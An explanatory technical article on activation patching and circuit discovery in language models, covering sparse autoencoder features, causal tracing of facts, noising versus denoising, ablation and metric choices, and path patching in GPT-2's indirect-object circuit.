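# Activation patching and circuit discovery: tracing how features produce a language model's output

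## What extracted features show and what they leave unexplained

Activation patching and circuit discovery are methods for working out how a language model produces its output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that people can follow. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well, and whatever rules it has learned are implicit in those weights rather than written by a person. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal value with its value from another run of the model and measures how the output changes. Circuit discovery uses many such tests, or estimates of them that take less compute, to find the small part of the network responsible for one behaviour.

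Both methods need a unit to test. Since about 2023, researchers have favoured the feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. They can now extract millions of features, but the resulting list of concepts does not explain how the model produced a particular answer.

### The parts of a transformer

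Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each one. It later multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually track the difference between two logits, such as the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a plausible wrong one.

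Between the two ends runs the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. It does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so that at any token position the stream is a running sum:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

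Here $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, $m^{(i)}$ is what its MLP block adds, and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term without changing the earlier ones.

Attention heads move information between token positions. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, a head's output at position $i$ is

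$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much position $i$ draws on each earlier position. A separate computation, using the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy. A head at the end of a sentence about Kobe Bryant might attend to "Bryant", but the weights alone don't show whether it copies his name, his sport or the state he played in.

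An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It expands the stream vector into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the stream's size. A neuron is one entry in that longer list, measured after the nonlinear function and before the projection.

### Why single neurons were hard to read

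Some neurons in image-recognition models respond to one clear thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and they can infer very little from its firing about what the model detected.

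The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept one of these directions. This causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint activity in others. The interference stays low if most concepts are absent from most text, since few are then active together. In one experiment, the researchers trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but when the features were rare it represented more of them, using directions that were no longer perpendicular. This demonstrates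 that superposition happens in toy networks, though the researchers acknowledged that they did not know how much of this carries over to real ones.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Suppose there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though it is harder to interpret. After this result and several failed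 attempts, the team stopped trying to train models whose neurons each represent one feature and instead extracted features from a model after training.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

The tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the finished model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

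$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The activation is $x$. Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, a vector of length one, and the feature's activation $f_i(x)$ measures how much of that direction $x$ contains. The bias $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever remains. To get the $f_i(x)$, the SAE multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the feature activations, and the penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input.

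Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. Marks and colleagues report errors of 1–15% for the much smaller Pythia-70M. The model's later layers use all of $x$, including the part the features miss, so an explanation based only on features is incomplete. The dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

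### How features get their labels

An SAE produces numbered directions, which people or other language models then name, mainly by running a large body of text through the model being studied and reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest SAE, practically all the strongest activations fell on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each of four hand-picked features, Templeton and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text at about a thousand activations fitted the proposed label. The text consistently fitted the label when activations were strong but fitted less closely when they were weak. The bridge feature, for example, also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

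A second method multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the tokens that an Arabic script feature promoted most were Arabic characters and pieces of them. The feature was also active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the same idea to inputs as well as outputs, using the weights alone to work out which input tokens activate a feature and which output tokens it promotes.

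This calculation covers only the feature's direct effect on the output and skips everything that later layers do with the feature, so it works best near the end of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that the easiest features to label were those in early layers that detect particular tokens and those in late layers that promote particular tokens. Features in between are more abstract, and labelling them may also require looking at which other features they connect to.

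### Being active and being a cause

A label of the first kind describes when a feature fires but not whether the output depends on it. SAE training doesn't test this dependence, because it uses only activations and never the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues noted that features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text without affecting what the network does. The list of promoted tokens is better evidence but can also mislead. The feature's effect on those tokens may be too small to matter, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made them very unlikely. So Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the model's activations and confirmed that predictions of Arabic text got worse.

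Researchers studied the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet both by observing what activates it and by changing its activation. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same typo in English prose. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that these observations concern what the feature responds to. They then forced its activation to three times its usual maximum while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have had without the bug. These interventions are causal evidence that the feature can change the output, but because they push it far outside its normal range, they do not show how much it contributes on an ordinary prompt.

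Ablation, here setting an active feature to zero, comes closer to answering that question. The same team gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn, measuring the effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is close to the chain of facts a person would use to answer. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When the prompt was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little. The team called the example somewhat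 cherry-picked. With some other choices of the wrong answer, the important features included ones only broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, the important features mainly reflected the input or output and showed no interesting intermediate steps. Even so, the example shows that ranking features by activation can miss the ones the answer depends on.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for the same mismatch in a random sample of 100 features per layer in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave each feature an input score, for whether the tokens that activate it match the tokens it should promote, and an output score, for whether amplifying it makes those promoted tokens more likely. Few features scored high on both. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, while a feature for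 "hair" showed the reverse pattern. Amplifying "hair" after the words "She saw a" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Amplifying "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model began repeating "school". The model was continuing as if the last word had been "primary", so the feature did affect the output through the later layers, but not in the way its label suggests.

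A feature's effect on the output also varies between prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few features shifted them in a consistent direction. The effects varied most for features involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt, as one would expect, since the word to be copied is different each time.

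Suppose a Lakers feature is active while the model answers "Sacramento", and nobody has ablated it yet. The feature may be a cause of the answer, in which case removing it would make "Sacramento" less likely. It may be a by-product that the name Kobe Bryant activates but this answer doesn't depend on, because the model gets from Bryant to California by another route. Or it may be one of several redundant causes, each able to produce the answer if another is missing.

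By-products are a familiar problem in work with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies how models write rhyming couplets, therefore uses two definitions. An internal state is compatible with planning if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from it much better than from states at other positions. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing it with the state from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

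Redundancy is at least as much of a problem, and it seems to be common in SAEs because they often split one concept among several features. The Arabic-script feature does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. When Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", they found three features active on the word "Digital", all feeding the same later features. Removing one of three such features may barely change the answer, and removing a by-product won't change it either, so a researcher who gets a null result from a single ablation has to remove the whole group to tell the two cases apart. Labels don't help, since researchers have found two features that both stand for "green", only one of which changes the model's answer.

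Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of this work, describes its approach as first identifying features, "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations", and then describing "the processes, or circuits, by which these features interact to produce model outputs". Saying that the model "uses" a feature is a causal claim, and extracting and labelling the feature does not establish it. The need for the first step is also now in dispute, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of plain neurons that were as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. But being able to interpret a neuron does not show that the model uses it either. For both neurons and features, the way to find out is to change the value and see what happens to the output.

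## Activation patching: testing causes by swapping internal values, 2020 to 2022

Setting a feature to zero is a natural way to remove it, because most features are zero on most text. This works less well for an attention head or an MLP block, whose output is almost never zero on real text and usually carries several kinds of information. Activation patching instead replaces the output with its value from another run of the model. If the inputs to the two runs differ in only one respect, patching is more selective than zeroing, because it mainly changes the information that distinguishes the inputs. Researchers in several lines of work developed the method between 2020 and 2022, and called it causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention or causal tracing.

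### Three runs and an indirect effect

Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", a pair that Marks and colleagues use to study subject–verb agreement. A model should prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second, so a suitable metric is

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

This is the logit difference again, since a log probability is a logit minus a constant that all words share.

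Call "The teacher" the clean input and "The teachers" the corrupted one, although nothing is wrong with it. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The test then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The teacher", and the researcher records $m$.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The teachers", and the researcher saves its internal values.
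3. In the patched run, the model reads "The teacher" again, but the researcher overwrites one value $a$ with the value saved from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything that depends on $a$, and the researcher records $m$ again.

The indirect effect of $a$ is the change in the metric between the clean and the patched run:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

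For example, suppose $m$ is −3 on "The teacher", which makes "is" about 20 times as likely as "are", and +2 on "The teachers", which makes "are" about 7 times as likely as "is". The total effect of changing the noun is then 5. If overwriting the output of one attention head moves $m$ from −3 to −1, the indirect effect of that head is 2, or 40% of the total. "Is" remains more likely than "are", so a researcher who looked only at the model's top answer would conclude that the head has no effect.

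Repeating the third run for every head and MLP block shows where the difference between singular and plural matters. Because each value needs its own run, later work replaced many of these tests with gradient estimates.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mediation analysis comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. It separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, from the rest. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin, a mediator, affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the internal parts of a language model as mediators between the prompt and the output in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A model is easier to study than a patient in one respect, because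 a researcher can run the same sentence under every intervention but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Their metric was the probability of the less stereotypical word divided by that of the more stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the same ratio was about 13.1. To measure a direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held one component at its "nurse" value. To measure an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that component to its "man" value, which is the patched run described above.

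For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose continuation shows whether the model takes "she" to be the nurse or the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, partly because many of the others shifted the output in the opposite direction. The heads acted mostly independently. Across models, the effect of patching all heads together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%.

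This was evidence that a behaviour can depend on a small part of a model, and it encouraged the search for circuits. It did not establish what the ten heads compute. Vig and colleagues found that, of the three strongest heads, one attended to the stereotypical referent, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other person in the sentence. These attention patterns are suggestive, but observing them is not a further causal test.

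### Swaps that test an algorithm

A patched value can have a large indirect effect even if no one knows what it represents. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, made a more specific prediction. They studied BERT, an earlier transformer that learned to fill in masked words, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence entails the first. A short algorithm solves every example of this kind by working out how the two nouns are related and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

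If BERT uses this algorithm, some internal vector should hold the relation between the nouns. Replacing that vector with its counterpart from another example should reverse BERT's answer when the two examples have different relations and leave it unchanged when they have the same one. The researchers called this swap an interchange intervention. Probes didn't help much in choosing where to make it, because they could read the relation from 34 of the 36 candidate locations. After some trial swaps, the team chose one location and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair among its 2,678 examples. A search through the results found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted outcome. If swaps had changed the answers at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$. The match is therefore very unlikely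 to be luck, but the largest group holds less than 4% of the data. The team tested only one location thoroughly and did not search exhaustively for groups, so BERT may follow the algorithm on more of the data.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the method a formal basis. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, stores the sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. Researchers can test this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) while overwriting $L$ with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $4+5+3=12$, which neither input would give alone. If the same holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each intervention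 on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same result.

They applied this to a harder inference task with several quantifiers and negations per sentence. BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly matched the structure of the proposed algorithm, while a simpler recurrent network reached 46% and did not match it. High accuracy does not guarantee a match, though. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every input correctly but fails the swap test for a proposed algorithm.

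*Causal Abstraction* (2023) later set out a general theory, still centred on interchange interventions, that scores partial matches between the network and the algorithm by the share of swaps with the predicted outcome. A match is informative only if the translation between network states and algorithm states is reasonably simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that without this restriction the translation can be highly entangled and give little intuition about what the network does.

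### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the answer is "Seattle". They made the corrupted input by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then ran the model on this noisy input while restoring one internal value from the clean run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Their indirect effect therefore starts from the corrupted run:

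$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, one clean value}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the end of the prompt in late layers recovered much of that loss, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. The new finding was that restoring the stream at the last token of the subject after layer 15, long before the model produces its answer, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

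To see which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 points for attention. In another experiment, they restored the stream but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers still did. This suggests that the middle MLP blocks are essential to processing the subject's name. The researchers hypothesized that these blocks recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt.

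They tested the hypothesis by editing the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP block so that, for example, the vector standing for "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris". The edits worked well, and the edited models also applied the new fact to rephrased prompts. Many readers took this success as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts are stored, but researchers later challenged that conclusion.

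### Noising and denoising

The teacher example used noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Causal tracing used denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose two internal values, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is either the larger or the smaller of the two.

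| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Denoise $a$ alone | Noise $a$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $\max(1,0)=1$, fully restored | $\max(0,1)=1$, no change |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $\min(1,0)=0$, no change | $\min(0,1)=0$, fully lost |

With the maximum, either value is enough by itself, so denoising finds both and noising one at a time finds neither. With the minimum, both values are needed, so noising finds both and denoising finds neither. Denoising thus tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the value is necessary to maintain it. Real models contain both kinds of structure. The maximum resembles the redundant features of the previous section, and also the backup heads that take over when a researcher disables another head. The minimum resembles a chain in which a later head can't work without an earlier one.

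Denoising can also restore the output through a single late value, leaving the rest of the circuit undiscovered. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of all the earlier steps.

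Recent studies often run both tests, which together give better evidence when they agree than either gives alone. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines three decisions that a model makes while writing out a deduction: which premise to use, whether to stop selecting premises, and which rule to apply. For each decision, denoising about 3% of the attention heads restored most of the clean behaviour, and noising the same heads removed most of it. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more spread out.

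### What to put in the value's place

Researchers can also overwrite a value without choosing a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on some other input. Patching from a matched prompt is a controlled form of resample ablation.

Suppose, for example, that a head adds 4 to $m$ when the subject is singular and 6 when it is plural, and that half the subjects in the dataset are singular. On "The teacher", zero ablation changes $m$ by −4, mean ablation changes it by +1, and patching from "The teachers" changes it by +2. Zero ablation gives the opposite sign from the other two, so the head appears to promote "are" after a singular noun. This happens because zero ablation mostly removes the 5 that the head adds on average, which doesn't depend on whether the noun is singular or plural. Mean ablation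 keeps that average, and patching from "The teachers" compares singular with plural directly.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can detect. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking values from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find where it represents the language. Patching between "The teacher" and "The teachers" will miss any component that responds to both in the same way, such as one that predicts that a verb comes next, even if the model needs that component to answer. The choice also affects the circuits researchers build from such tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a different type of ablation may yield a different circuit for the same model and task.

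Gaussian noise raises a separate problem, because the model never saw noisy embeddings in training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing experiment on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, once with noise and once with a swapped subject, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The effect of restoring MLP blocks at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was not prominent with swapped subjects. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

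Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in a different task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". In clean runs, certain late heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers swapped a name, these heads attended to the other person, as they normally would. When they added noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. So noise seems to remove the intended information and also disrupt the mechanism that would have used it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. They still recommend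 swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists.

### What to measure

Meng and colleagues measured probability, while most later circuit work uses the logit difference. The main argument for logits is that the residual stream is a sum, so a component can add a fixed amount to a logit difference whatever the other components are doing, whereas its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

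Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. In the John and Mary task, two heads in GPT-2 small consistently lower the logit of the correct name. After the swap, the model gave that name an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the variation among ordinary heads. Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which reduced the starting probability to 0.0005. Both heads were still detectable by logit difference, but no longer by probability.

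The metric also affects the account of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP blocks at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, it fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so by the logit difference the middle tokens mattered more than the last one.

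Restoring a window of 3, 5 or 10 layers at once also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study. The layers evidently interact, unlike the nearly independent heads in the gender-bias study, so the result applies to the window rather than to the layer at its centre. These checks suggest that the early site exists but is less sharply confined to the middle layers and the last subject token than it appeared in the first plots.

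The logit difference can also mislead. In a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and makes its predictions more equal will raise the right answer relative to the wrong one, which looks like partial restoration. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately. KL divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another, so it registers every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy changes only when a patch flips the top answer, so it is a poor guide when many components each contribute a little, though it can be adequate for checking a finished circuit.

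### The objection from editing

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the fact there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could produce correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a given layer, edited the fact at that layer with ROME, and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer.

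The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. ROME had achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for the tracing effect to explain. The choice of layer explained much less in the other tests, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It added the most when the editing task imitated causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target. Even then, the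 best policy was to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues attribute this result to a difference between tracing and editing. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present and can affect the answer as the model processes a prompt. Editing requires a place where a change to the weights will override that information, and many places will work because every layer adds to the same residual stream. This undermines the claim that ROME's success proved tracing had found where facts are stored. It does not refute the measured indirect effects, and Hase and colleagues say they consider tracing informative about where MLP blocks carry factual information.

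### What a patching result establishes

A patching result shows how much replacing one internal value with another changes a metric on particular prompts. This is causal evidence, which a probe or a feature label cannot provide. Finding no effect establishes less, because redundancy can hide a cause. The size of an effect also does not show what the value represents, unless the researcher has predicted the outcome of specific swaps, as Geiger and colleagues did. The value may play a different role, or none, on prompts that were not tested.

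A less obvious limit concerns combinations. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, noising $a$ has no effect while $b$ is 1 and a complete effect once $b$ is 0, so one measurement of $a$ does not say what $a$ will do after something else has changed. Yet explanations of circuits often assume that it does, because they combine effects measured one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse the case in which a component $A$ feeds a later component $B$. Patching $A$ lets $B$ recompute, and patching $B$ leaves $A$ clean, so neither test measures the effect of $B$ after $A$ has changed. Their remedy is two more runs, both with $A$ changed, one with $B$ replaced and one with $B$ held at its clean value. Writing $m(A,B)$ for the metric and marking replaced values with a prime, the quantity of interest is

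$$\left[m(A',B') - m(A',B)\right] - \left[m(A,B') - m(A,B)\right]$$

It is zero if the effect of $B$ is the same whether or not $A$ has changed. For $\max(a,b)$, it is −1, because noising $b$ has no effect on the output when $a$ is clean but lowers it from 1 to 0 when $a$ is corrupted.

Kadu and colleagues ran this test on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small that take part in the John and Mary task. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts found similarly small changes. For this pair, the single measurement of the later head's effect therefore still held when the earlier head was changed. The researchers call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

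## The first circuits traced by hand, 2022 to 2023

If patching an attention head makes the right answer less likely, the head may have written that answer directly to the output, or it may have supplied information that a later head needed. Ordinary activation patching can't distinguish these cases, because the model recomputes everything after the patched value. In 2022 researchers began to patch individual connections between components, which let them trace how information travels from the prompt to the answer.

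### The model as a graph

These studies treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads, MLP blocks, the input embeddings and the output logits. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second node's input. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, it has an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which gives more than 11,000 edges. A circuit is a small subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour.

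An edge can enter an attention head through its queries, keys or values. As Elhage and colleagues describe, the head computes a query vector $W_Q x_i$ at the position that receives information and a key vector $W_K x_j$ at each position it might draw on. The match between query and key sets the attention weight $A_{ij}$. The value vector $W_V x_j$ holds what the head copies. An earlier component can therefore change which positions a head attends to, through its queries or keys, or what it copies, through its values.

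### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes a component's output only as one chosen later component receives it. Call the earlier component the sender and the later one the receiver. The test takes four runs:

1. The model reads the corrupted input, and the researcher saves the sender's output.
2. The model reads the clean input, and the researcher saves the output of every head.
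3. The model reads the clean input again. The researcher gives the sender its corrupted output, holds every other head at its clean output, and records what arrives at the receiver.
4. The model reads the clean input once more. The researcher changes only what the receiver reads, using the recording from run 3, lets the model recompute everything after it, and measures the metric.

Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks the routes that reach the receiver through them. In run 4 the sender keeps its clean output, so the measurement excludes its effects on the rest of the model.

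Suppose a sender writes 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, a later head doubles the sender's value, and the model's output is the sum of the two. The clean output is 1 + 2 = 3. Patching the sender in the ordinary way lowers the output to 0. Patching only the path from the sender to the output gives 0 + 2 = 2, and patching only the path from the sender to the later head gives 1 + 0 = 1. So two thirds of the sender's effect passes through the later head. In a real model, the effects of separate paths may not sum to the total effect.

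Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks between the sender and receiver recompute, so a path they count as direct between two heads may run through those blocks.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Their main example is the task with two names that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare kinds of corruption. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of them. To corrupt the input, the researchers put three unrelated names into the same sentence, so no name appears twice and there is no right answer.

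A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they found by working backwards from the output.

Wang and colleagues began with the path from each head to the logits at the end of the prompt. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (head 6 of layer 9, and so on, counting from zero) caused the largest drops in the logit difference. These heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7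 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers help the model avoid confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

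What these heads pass on could be the name to avoid or the place to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers took the heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed the other way. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both signals moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position matters more than the name, which means that the heads mainly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

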